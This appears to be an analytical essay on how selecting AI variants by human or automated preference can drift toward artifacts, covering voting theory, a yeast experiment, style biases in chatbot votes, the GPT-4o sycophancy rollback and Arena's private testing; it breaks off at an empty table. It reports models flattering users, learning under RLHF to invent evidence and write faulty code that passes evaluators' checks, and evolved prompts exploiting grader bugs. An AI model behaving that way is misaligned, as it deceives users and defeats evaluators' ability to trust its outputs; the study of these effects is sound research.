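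If both numbers in the numbers game have a maximum, some variants can beat all the others, but the hill-climber only hovers near them. Close to the maximum, few changes can raise both numbers, so more of the successful changes raise one number and lower the other by more. Funes and Pujals suggest that smaller changes near the maximum might help.

It is unclear how closely people's judgments of AI answers resemble any of these games. Bucci and Pollack, in *Geometrical Aspects of Co-evolution*, show that a large class of coevolution problems can be represented as comparisons of numbers on several dimensions, so the games are less unusual than they look. But a rule that stays the same everywhere is a strong assumption, because judges who want more detail in a terse answer usually want less in a very long one.

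### Majority votes over several features

In a more realistic case, each judge has an ideal combination of features and always prefers the variant closer to it. With one feature, these preferences are single-peaked, so majority votes don't cycle. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains that with two features, different majorities can want to move a variant in different directions.

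McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that if there are at least two dimensions and no point is unbeaten, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. The second condition is easy to meet, because an unbeaten point exists only if the voters' ideals are arranged around it with a special kind of symmetry.

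For example, suppose three judges have ideals at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), where the two numbers measure warmth and detail from an arbitrary zero. The table gives each variant's distance from each judge's ideal, so lower is better.

| Incumbent | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Who voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | – |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 2 and 3 |
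| (2.8, −2.8) | 3.96 | 3.05 | 7.35 | 1 and 2 |
| (−2.7, −2.7) | 3.82 | 7.22 | 7.22 | 1 and 3 |
| (6.6, 6.6) | 9.33 | 7.09 | 7.09 | 2 and 3 |

In every vote, two judges gain slightly and the third loses a lot. After four votes, the incumbent is much further from all three ideals than the original was. The same method works again from there, so the result can get worse without limit.

The 1979 version of the theorem needs much weaker assumptions. McKelvey assumes that each voter's preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Nearly every possible variant then belongs to the top cycle.

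The path in the table requires carefully chosen jumps. Feld and colleagues argue that plausible agendas tend to end near the middle. Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel (1981), in *Limiting Distributions for Continuous State Markov Voting Models*, support this with a model that draws each challenger at random from the options that would beat the incumbent. When voters prefer options closer to their ideals and the majority decides, the incumbent in the long run is usually near the centre of those ideals, and very near it if the ideals are nearly symmetric. They conclude that the chaos "is not probabilistically significant". Small modifications should also tend to move the variant towards the centre. Far from all the ideals, the judges roughly agree on which direction is better, so most small changes that win bring the variant closer to every judge's ideal.

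That is a good reason not to expect McKelvey's worst case from ordinary product development, but it depends on developers trying changes in many directions. A company that kept proposing changes along a path like the one in the table would not be protected.

### One person, a thousand small steps

Drift can happen even when judges agree. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man wearing a device that causes pain, with a dial that he can turn up but never down. Each advance pays him $10,000. As White (2017) describes the case, the man can't feel any difference between adjacent settings, but he can between settings far apart. At every setting he prefers to go one further, since he will be richer and feel no worse. At setting 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to turn the device off.

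If we treat this as winner-stays selection, the challenger wins 1,000 times in a row, and the final incumbent would then lose to the original. The cycle in Tversky's gambles has the same structure, as does the earlier example in which each variant was friendlier and slightly less accurate than the last.

Philosophers disagree about whether the man's preferences form a cycle. Some argue that, since he feels no pain at setting 0 and terrible pain at setting 1,000, some adjacent settings must feel different even if he can't tell them apart, so some of his choices are mistakes. Quinn accepts that the preferences form a cycle and argues that the man should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and stick to it.

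The two views suggest different remedies for developers. If each update causes a real loss of accuracy that judges don't notice, a more sensitive test could detect it after each update. If judges would knowingly accept each trade, only a limit set beforehand or a comparison with a much older variant would show that the total loss is too large.

### Yeast that lost to its ancestor

A laboratory experiment has produced this kind of sequence in yeast. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, worked with populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations. The laboratory had frozen samples along the way, so the researchers could revive old strains and make them compete with their descendants.

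In one population, the clone from generation 335 was 3.8% fitter than the founder (generation 0), and the clone from generation 1,000 was 1.2% fitter than the one from generation 335. The clone from generation 1,000 often lost to the founder, even though adding the two gains would make it about 5% fitter. It could still win if it began with a large enough share of the population.

The cause was a virus. The founder carried a "killer" virus that made its host release a toxin and also protected the host against that toxin. The steps were:

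1. By generation 335, the yeast had gained a useful mutation in its own genes, and its virus had stopped making the toxin but still gave protection.
2. By generation 1,000, the yeast had gained another useful mutation, and the virus no longer gave protection either. This did no harm while none of its competitors made the toxin.
3. When the researchers put the last clone together with the founder, the founder's toxin killed it.

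Buskirk and colleagues confirmed the explanation by removing the virus from the founder. The last clone was then 4.3% fitter than the founder, whatever the starting mix.

The defective viruses spread because they outcompeted intact viruses inside each cell, not because they helped the yeast. In direct tests they had no measurable effect on the yeast's fitness unless one competing strain made the toxin and the other lacked protection from it. Selection therefore acted at two levels, among the yeast and among their viruses, and neither preserved protection against a toxin that had disappeared.

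The component changes were common among 142 populations from the same founder. About half had lost or weakened their ability to kill by generation 1,000, and about 10% had lost both the toxin and the protection. None lost protection while keeping the toxin. The populations were not fully independent, because many of the viral mutations were probably already present at low levels in the shared starting culture. Buskirk and colleagues demonstrated the full sequence of wins followed by a loss in only one population, so they did not measure how often it occurs.

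*Failure to progress* (Greig and Ono, 2021) describes this as the first demonstration of such a sequence within a single line of descent. An earlier yeast study reported one, but Buskirk and colleagues argue that it probably compared strains that lived at the same time rather than ancestors and their descendants.

The parallel with AI variants is partial, because yeast strains attack each other directly, whereas one chatbot's answer doesn't damage another's. But AI variants can also lose an ability that current comparisons never test. For example, if judges stopped asking for translations, a series of updates could each win while translation got worse, and the decline would show only when judges asked for translations again.

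### Evidence from AI variants

Developers who keep their old variants can repeat the yeast researchers' test with little effort. The test is a standard check in coevolution research, where researchers match the best candidate of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations. If progress is steady, candidates beat older opponents by larger margins, whereas a regular cycle produces alternating bands of wins and losses.

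Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 such charts in published papers, and none showed the regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten were an irregular patchwork. Cartlidge and Bullock's own simulations of rock, paper, scissors showed that a patchwork can come from irregular cycles or from random drift, so losing to an ancestor is a warning sign but doesn't identify the cause.

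The evidence on AI variants chosen by people is indirect. Funes, Sklar and colleagues (1998) evolved game-playing programs by matching them against people on the internet, but the programs survived by winning games, not by being preferred. Meta's successive chatbot versions are a closer example. Their rising win rate against GPT-4o is evidence that they didn't return to their starting point, but it doesn't establish that the seventh version would beat the third. Arena's votes compare models that companies released for many different reasons and that weren't produced by a chain of human votes.

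None of these is a direct test of drift. A direct test would need a long chain of variants in which people's votes alone decided each replacement, followed by votes between the last variant and each of its ancestors. Until someone reports such a test, the best evidence is the small cyclic component in Arena's votes. It suggests that the last variant would usually beat its ancestors, though even a small cyclic component matters more when each variant is nearly identical to the one it replaces.

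## How selection exploits flaws in the comparison

Even without a cycle in judges' preferences, a variant can beat all its ancestors and still be worse than they were, if judges reward something other than quality. Selection favours whatever wins votes, so the effect of a small flaw in the comparison can grow with every round.

### One quality and one artifact

Suppose that in each round, developers make two modified copies of the current variant and keep the one that judges prefer. Let q be the change in a copy's quality and a the change in some artifact, such as length. Judges respond to

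v = q + b·a

where b is the weight they give the artifact. Assume that q and a are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that there are enough votes for the copy with the higher v always to win. If σ stands for spread (the standard deviation), the average gains per round follow in four steps:

1. The spread of v is σ(v) = √(σ(q)² + b²·σ(a)²).
2. The higher of two independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1/√π, or 0.564, spreads above the mean. The winner's v therefore rises by 0.564·σ(v).
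3. On average, quality accounts for a share σ(q)²/σ(v)² of any rise in v. The gain in quality is therefore 0.564·σ(q)²/σ(v).
4. The rest of the rise comes from b·a. Dividing it by b gives the gain in the artifact, 0.564·b·σ(a)²/σ(v).

With b = 0.5 and an artifact spread of 2, the results are:

| | Quality spread 1 | Quality spread 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Gain in the artifact | 0.80 | 1.11 |
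| Gain in v | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Chance that the better copy wins | 75% | 56% |

Judges weight a unit of the artifact half as much as a unit of quality, but selection still increases the artifact more, because the copies differ more in it. The ratio of the artifact's gain to the gain in quality is b·σ(a)²/σ(q)², which is 2 in the first column and 50 in the second.

The quality spread could shrink once developers have used up the easy improvements. Quality then almost stops rising, but v, the only quantity the votes measure, still rises 72% as fast as before. Something similar happens if quality varies as much as before but is hard for judges to see. If the quality spread is 1 and judges notice only a fifth of any difference, quality rises by 0.11 per round while the artifact rises by 1.11.

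Random noise in the votes reduces both gains by the same proportion, so it slows the process without changing its direction. In strict winner-stays selection, where one modified copy faces the incumbent, both gains are 29% smaller. Both gains grow with the number of candidates, and keeping the best of ten copies instead of the best of two multiplies them by 2.7. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a rule of this kind, which draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward.

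Independence between quality (q) and the artifact (a) matters more. If changes that add to the artifact also tend to lower quality, selection can make the variant worse. With a quality spread of 0.2, quality falls whenever the correlation between q and a is below −0.2. At −0.5, it falls by about 0.04 per round, even though the judges care about quality and always vote as they intend.

### Why a test for cycles can't find the artifact

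If every judge gives the artifact the same weight, v is a single number for each variant, and it can serve as the Bradley-Terry score. Take three variants, again with b = 0.5:

| Variant | Quality | Artifact | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the difference in v between two variants is the log-odds that the one with the higher v wins, C beats B 62% of the time, B beats A 62% of the time, and C beats A 73% of the time. The log-odds around the loop sum to zero, so Bradley-Terry fits these votes perfectly, but it ranks the variants in the reverse order of their quality.

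According to Xing, a shared tendency to favour some feature generally reverses the result of a comparison whenever it outweighs the difference in value that judges notice. An artifact can leave a cyclic component if its weight varies from pair to pair, for instance if judges notice length only when the difference in length is large. But the absence of a cyclic component is not evidence that the votes measure quality. Finding an artifact requires information from outside the votes, such as a count of correct answers or an experiment that changes the artifact and keeps the content the same.

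### Length and formatting

Most of the evidence on length and formatting comes from votes on ordinary answers. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model. Visitors then asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous answers. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Its share was 57% when the two answers were similar in length and rose to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

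These percentages overstate the effect of length, because some assistants both wrote more and gave better answers. Analysts therefore add style features to the Bradley-Terry model alongside a score for each AI model. The table uses their estimates to show how often an answer would win if it had one standard deviation more of a feature than an otherwise evenly matched opponent.

| Votes | Length | Bold text | List items |
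|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first round | 54% | 56% | 57% |
| Huang and colleagues, second round | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Compar:IA, France | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| SciArena, researchers | 54% | – | – |
| Arena, 2024 | 56% | 50% | 51% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the French study measures style differences on another scale. The first row is based on only 795 votes, and its length effect is not distinguishable from zero. Long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, which makes the effects of length and formatting hard to separate in the model.

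The French votes come from Compar:IA, a government-run voting site. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 decisive votes on 116 models. One standard deviation more bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning after they accounted for other formatting, and 11% after they also accounted for length and language. Varied vocabulary had a larger association, 17%. The association for bold text was 16% when users had written a single message before voting and 3% when they had written more. Users who look longer may care less about formatting, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups could differ in other ways.

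It is unclear how much of this is an artifact. Extra length went with 45% higher odds when answers were shorter than the median but only 6% when they were longer, which is what one would expect if short answers often leave something out. Bold text may also make an answer easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies the presentation of fixed content could separate the two explanations. (Leaderboards can adjust their scores for style, but the same ambiguity affects the adjusted scores.)

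Expertise seems to reduce some artifacts. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers on answers to questions about scientific literature. Length affected these votes about half as much as it did on general voting sites, though the answers' standard format may explain some of the difference. These voters also favoured citations that supported the answer and penalised irrelevant ones by about the same amount. Users of Search Arena, a site for comparing AI search tools, rewarded both kinds almost equally.

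Surface features can also sway experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Surface features predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than those two ratings did, although these features included ratings of clarity and completeness, which are partly aspects of quality. The most preferred AI model, GPT-OSS 120B, received failing marks for harmlessness in 18% of ratings, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3 70B, which came second from last in preference. The AI models answered different mixes of cases, so this isn't a fair ranking of their safety. Still, a clinic that chose a model on votes alone would not have known about the failing marks.

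### Agreement, flattery and confidence

Experiments give more direct evidence about flattery, because researchers can control how much an answer flatters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one using hypothetical situations and the other live conversations. Participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity.

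More flattery doesn't always win more votes. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares answers at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Ratings rose from the critical answers to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for the two most flattering levels. In most conditions, participants didn't find those answers warmer either.

So the term b·a in the model, which grows without limit, is wrong for flattery. If approval rises to a peak and then falls, selection moves the variant towards the peak and keeps it there. The harm depends on how far the most popular amount of agreement is from the right amount. Users may also object less to flattery in some settings. In the five-level study, ratings seemed to fall less for some personal conflicts.

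Existing vote data contain a weaker version of the same preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections, including Chatbot Arena votes, with a grader that takes into account whether the user was right. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate and therefore wasn't flattery. Human voters thus don't favor flattery everywhere, though a preference confined to certain topics could still affect a model trained on many such votes. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, the subject of the next section, is the best-known case in a product.

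There is less evidence on confident tone. A 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues is the usual source for the claim that people overlook errors in assertive answers. The more recent test by Tripathi and colleagues used AI judges instead of people and reported a combined result for assertiveness, elaboration and flattery.

### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

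For the stories, they trained the model with reward models that predicted human judgments, including one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because people who checked programs in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

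Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. With one reward model, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers about stories, up from 41% before training. For programs, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 18 points. The trained model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the story, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

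In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind this result and concluded that major bugs could account for a significant part of the findings. The training program had cut most of the stories so short that the model lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model's input left out the story entirely. When they corrected these faults for one of the experiments, training no longer raised the reward at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so the size of the effect on people under realistic training remains unknown.

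The selection model helps explain both results. A model without access to the story can't improve its accuracy, so its possible answers differ mainly in how convincing they are. This resembles the case with a quality spread of 0.2. Once the model had access to the story, it could earn reward by answering correctly. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but a fair illustration of what to expect when a task is too hard for the model and its judges can't check the answer.

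Huang and colleagues provide newer evidence on training with votes. After the first round, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. In the second round, the style-adjusted scores of eight of the ten assistants moved closer to that of a reference assistant NVIDIA had built from the same base model. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, going from 207 points behind the reference to 35 behind, and its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. A gap of 100 points means that the higher-scoring assistant has a win rate of 64%.

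Assistants could also improve without giving longer answers. The one trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305 without falling in the ranking. The DeepSeek agent's change may have been a real improvement, since answers of 61 tokens were probably too short to be useful.

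Another assistant, trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, gained 68 points with human voters, but its score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety. Across the ten assistants, changes in human ratings had no clear relation to changes on capability benchmarks. The experiment had no comparison group that trained for three more days without the votes, so it can't establish that the votes caused any of these changes.

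### Automated selection and *The Resolution Hypothesis*

Selection can exploit an automatic test in the same way, and researchers can repair such a test and see what remains. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied "agent evolution", in which one program proposes new instructions for an AI agent and another keeps the candidates that score higher on a set of tasks. The candidates may be prompts or "skills", files of advice on how to do certain kinds of work. The underlying model doesn't change.

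They hypothesise that the bottleneck is recognising better candidates, not producing them. To test this, they ran 100 skills on 11 command-line tasks, at least eight times per task. They showed the selectors only the first run or two and used the remaining runs to measure true quality.

| Selector | How often it picked the better of two skills |
|---|---|
| Score on one run | 49.7% |
| Rules of two published methods, two runs | 48.6% |
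| AI judges reading a record of the run | 45.4–49.0% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. The skills differed only slightly. In a separate set of 100 skills, real differences accounted for about 3.4 points of the estimated gain from choosing the best skill for each task. That choice would have raised the success rate from 49.2% to an estimated 61.8%, but the same calculation gives 58.4% when all the skills are equally good, because some look better by luck.

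Selecting on such noisy scores makes versions appear to improve when they haven't. In 32 runs of the two published methods, the recorded scores rose by an average of 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on method and model. When Zeng and colleagues tested each version eight more times, the average changes were between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

Some published gains were much too large to be luck, so Zeng and colleagues examined 12 benchmarks with three models. For each benchmark, they picked the one rule in the evolved instructions that seemed most responsible for the gain and added only that rule, usually a sentence, to the original prompt. In the 27 cases where the full set of instructions had gained more than 3 points, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

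Many of these rules exploited the grading. One spreadsheet benchmark read cells without recalculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. A rule to write values instead of formulas raised one model's score from 35% to 75%. In 85 questions on a mathematics benchmark, one answer option was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This was the correct answer every time, so a model could earn those marks without doing any mathematics.

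Zeng and colleagues then repaired the benchmarks where they had found such shortcuts and rescored the same instructions. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Some of the remaining gains were real. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, better searching for articles still added 5 to 8 points. A rule can also help most tasks at once without exploiting a flaw. On a test of protecting users' private details, one sentence about leaving those details out matched the full gain, and the researchers found no shortcut in the grading.

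The spreadsheet benchmark also shows why selection finds shortcuts so easily. When the rule about formulas raised scores by about 30 points, all eight runs of one method with one model discovered it. After the repair, the rule still raised scores by about 6 points because the new software couldn't calculate some formulas. However, only 2 of 12 newly evolved sets of instructions kept the behaviour. A 6-point gain is two or three of the 39 tasks used for selection, which is hard to tell from luck.

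### What carries over to human judges

Repeating a comparison reduces random noise but does not remove a bias shared by all the measurements. Suppose that in the selection model, with a quality spread of 0.2, each measurement of v has a random error with a spread of 2. Quality then rises by 0.01 per round and the artifact by 0.50. Averaging 16 measurements reduces the spread of the error to 0.5 and roughly doubles both gains, to 0.02 and 0.99. A developer who responds to disappointing progress by collecting more votes will therefore also make the artifact grow faster.

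More measurement still helps when the comparison is sound. In one test, Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 runs per candidate instead of using one, and the final success rate rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. The selectors with near-50% accuracy saw only one or two runs per task, so their accuracy doesn't estimate that of human comparisons, which usually pool many votes. Near-copies are also somewhat easier to separate with direct votes, because one beats the other more decisively than their scores imply.

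Lucky scores, one cause of failure in agent evolution, are also less of a problem in winner-stays selection. In agent evolution, a mediocre candidate could get a lucky score, become the incumbent, and block better candidates that couldn't match that score. Winner-stays selection compares each challenger with the incumbent in a new set of votes, so the incumbent's earlier luck doesn't protect it unless the rule keeps a running tally.

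The figures for shortcuts don't transfer to people either. A grader that treats formulas as empty does so every time, but people vary in how much they care about bold text, and they can get tired of flattery. The measured effects of style on votes are also much smaller than a 40-point jump from one sentence. But small effects can add up over many rounds of selection if every round rewards the same feature.

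Flaws in human judgment are also harder to correct. Zeng and colleagues could restore an official grading method or mark answers by their meaning, then score the old outputs again. A person's preference for longer or more agreeable answers has no official version to restore, and part of that preference may be legitimate. Developers can still run the same test with human judges by adding only the suspected artifact to the old variant and measuring how much of the new variant's advantage it reproduces.

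## Two cases of selection by user preference

In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o that had done well in live tests, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. That spring a dispute also began over Chatbot Arena, where Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. In both cases, people's choices influenced which variant a company put forward, and critics said the choices had rewarded the wrong thing.

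### How OpenAI chose the April update

For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately and then combines them in one model. Training rewards answers according to several signals, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model uses memory.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately can miss this combined effect. Suppose a more flattering answer lowers the primary reward by 10 points, and each of three changes adds 4 points back. Flattery then lowers the total reward by 6 points with one change and by 2 with two, but raises it by 2 with all three, so training starts to increase flattery.

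In addition to the thumbs ratings, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day. Pre-release versions that relied heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

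Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, describe how OpenAI picked the final version. Their *New York Times* investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates, and OpenAI kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, then A/B tested those on some users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

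The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tested HH by hand and found that it prolonged conversations too readily and gave too much praise. OpenAI says that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees, however, told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for it, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI went ahead with the launch after good results from the other offline tests and from users.

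The rollout ended on Friday 25 April, and users immediately began complaining about flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a late-March update called GG.

GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG could at best have shown that HH was more sycophantic than GG, because a fault they shared would give neither an advantage.

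OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let volunteers try some versions early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

### An artifact, and perhaps a short-term measure

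Flattery, a comparison artifact, best explains the April case. OpenAI trained on users' approval and also used it to choose among the finished candidates. When staff examined HH, they concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions would confirm this, but OpenAI hasn't published that experiment.

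The evidence that users liked HH at first and later tired of it is weaker. Complaints arrived within two days, so the people who complained didn't take weeks to tire of the flattery. They may have been different people from those who liked it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so if 55% of them had preferred HH, 225 million would not have, which is more than enough for a public outcry. OpenAI's accounts give no win rates, sample sizes or test lengths, so they can't be used to determine whether users changed their minds or disagreed from the start.

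There is some evidence that frequent use, which also counted in HH's favour, is a poor measure of benefit. OpenAI and researchers at MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and surveyed more than 4,000 other users. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. (Unhappy people may also use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them.)

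The switch from GG to HH and back is not a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three variants. OpenAI also restored GG in response to complaints rather than a vote, so the return relied on a different measure from the one that had favoured HH.

### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT. It had deliberately made the new model less agreeable. The share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6%, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*. Within hours, users complained that GPT-5 was cold and robotic, and some felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option about a day later, then promised a warmer GPT-5 and added four preset personalities. It retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Farewell, GPT-4o*.

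Those complaints came from people who knew which model they were using and had just lost one they were used to. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and human evaluations to AI developers, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 without telling evaluators which was which. 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations on personal topics such as life advice and venting. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. The lead is about 1.5 standard errors, and two evenly matched models would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time, although Surge AI calls the preference clear. GPT-4o did this well even though evaluators reported sycophancy in 9% of its answers, against 2% of GPT-5's.

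An anonymous developer's website also let people vote without seeing the models' names, and a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. That is weak evidence, since people chose whether to post. The site told both models to give short, unformatted answers, and its prompts included technical problems, which Surge AI left out. VentureBeat reports that many technical users liked GPT-5's directness, while people who wanted emotional support or casual conversation often favoured GPT-4o.

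The two models therefore seem to have been close overall, with each preferred by different users and for different uses, so offering both was reasonable. But the conflict between approval and other goals continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

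### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues found Meta's private variants by asking anonymous models on Chatbot Arena who they were, using a script that collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025. They found 27 variants from Meta and ten from Google, plus 16 more from Meta in a smaller sample from Arena's separate leaderboard for images. These counts are estimates because models sometimes misstate their identity. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena, and the team entered its own private variants for the study.

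Arena didn't publish the scores of variants that a company withdrew, so the company could test many and publish only the best. The version that Meta listed also differed from the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the public version to the site.

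Companies also received very different amounts of data. On their busiest days, the most heavily sampled models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Extra votes make a score more precise without raising it, but developers can also train on the prompts they collect. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, the copy with no Arena data had a win rate of 23.5% against Llama 3.1 8B, and the copy with 70% Arena data had 49.9%. General knowledge didn't improve, as the same two copies scored 66.5% and 65.9% on the MMLU test. An AI judge decided the ArenaHard results, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain with human voters.

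Retiring models can affect the ranking too. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons without any announcement. In a simulation of four models, Singh and colleagues gradually changed the prompts from one type of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final position of all four.

### The best of N noisy scores

Testing many variants raises the best score even if they are all equally good. Suppose that each of N scores equals the same true value plus an independent random error. Let F(x) be the probability that one score is at most x. The probability that all N are at most x is then F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The best score is therefore higher on average than a single score, by

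∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

Singh and colleagues prove that this is positive for any N of 2 or more, as long as the scores contain some error.

If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the average excess is 0.56σ for two variants, 0.85σ for three, 1.54σ for ten, 2.00σ for 27 and 2.25σ for 50. The first few extra variants increase it most.

Arena uses the Elo scale, on which a score based on n decisive votes against evenly matched opponents has an error of about 347/√n points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would therefore score about 22 points too high, enough to raise its expected win rate from 50% to 53%.

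Real variants differ, so the one with the highest score is likely to be better than average as well as lucky. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors have one of 11. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or 22.8, and the best of 27 is about 46 points above average. Real differences account for 400/521 of the variance, or 77%. On average, then, the winner is about 35 points better than a typical variant, and the other 11 points are luck that would disappear if it were scored on new votes.

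### How large was the advantage?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. The two figures can't come from the same assumptions, because testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain. By the multiples above, the scores would need a spread of 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. Arena objected that the paper's choice of spread was arbitrary, so the simulation couldn't show what happens on the real site. Arena is right about the size of the effect, but the argument that the best score is biased holds for any spread.

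Singh and colleagues also ran two experiments on the site. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052. Four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended roughly 20 points either side, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, as Arena pointed out. But a company exploits that noise when it publishes the higher of two scores.

In the other experiment, two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests a real difference but does not establish one.

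Arena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula for identical variants gives 14, or slightly less if some votes are ties, so luck alone could plausibly explain Arena's figure. Arena also said that the bias fades as new votes arrive, and that any substantial gain must come from a better model. But "better" means more popular with Arena's voters, so new votes would not remove a lead that came from friendliness or formatting.

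Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter several variants, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It put open models' share at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributed to the critics. The gap comes mostly from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and that other models with downloadable weights received 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

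### What Arena changed

The main rule changes appear in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* and *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), and in the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, written when the site was called LMArena.

| Date | Rule |
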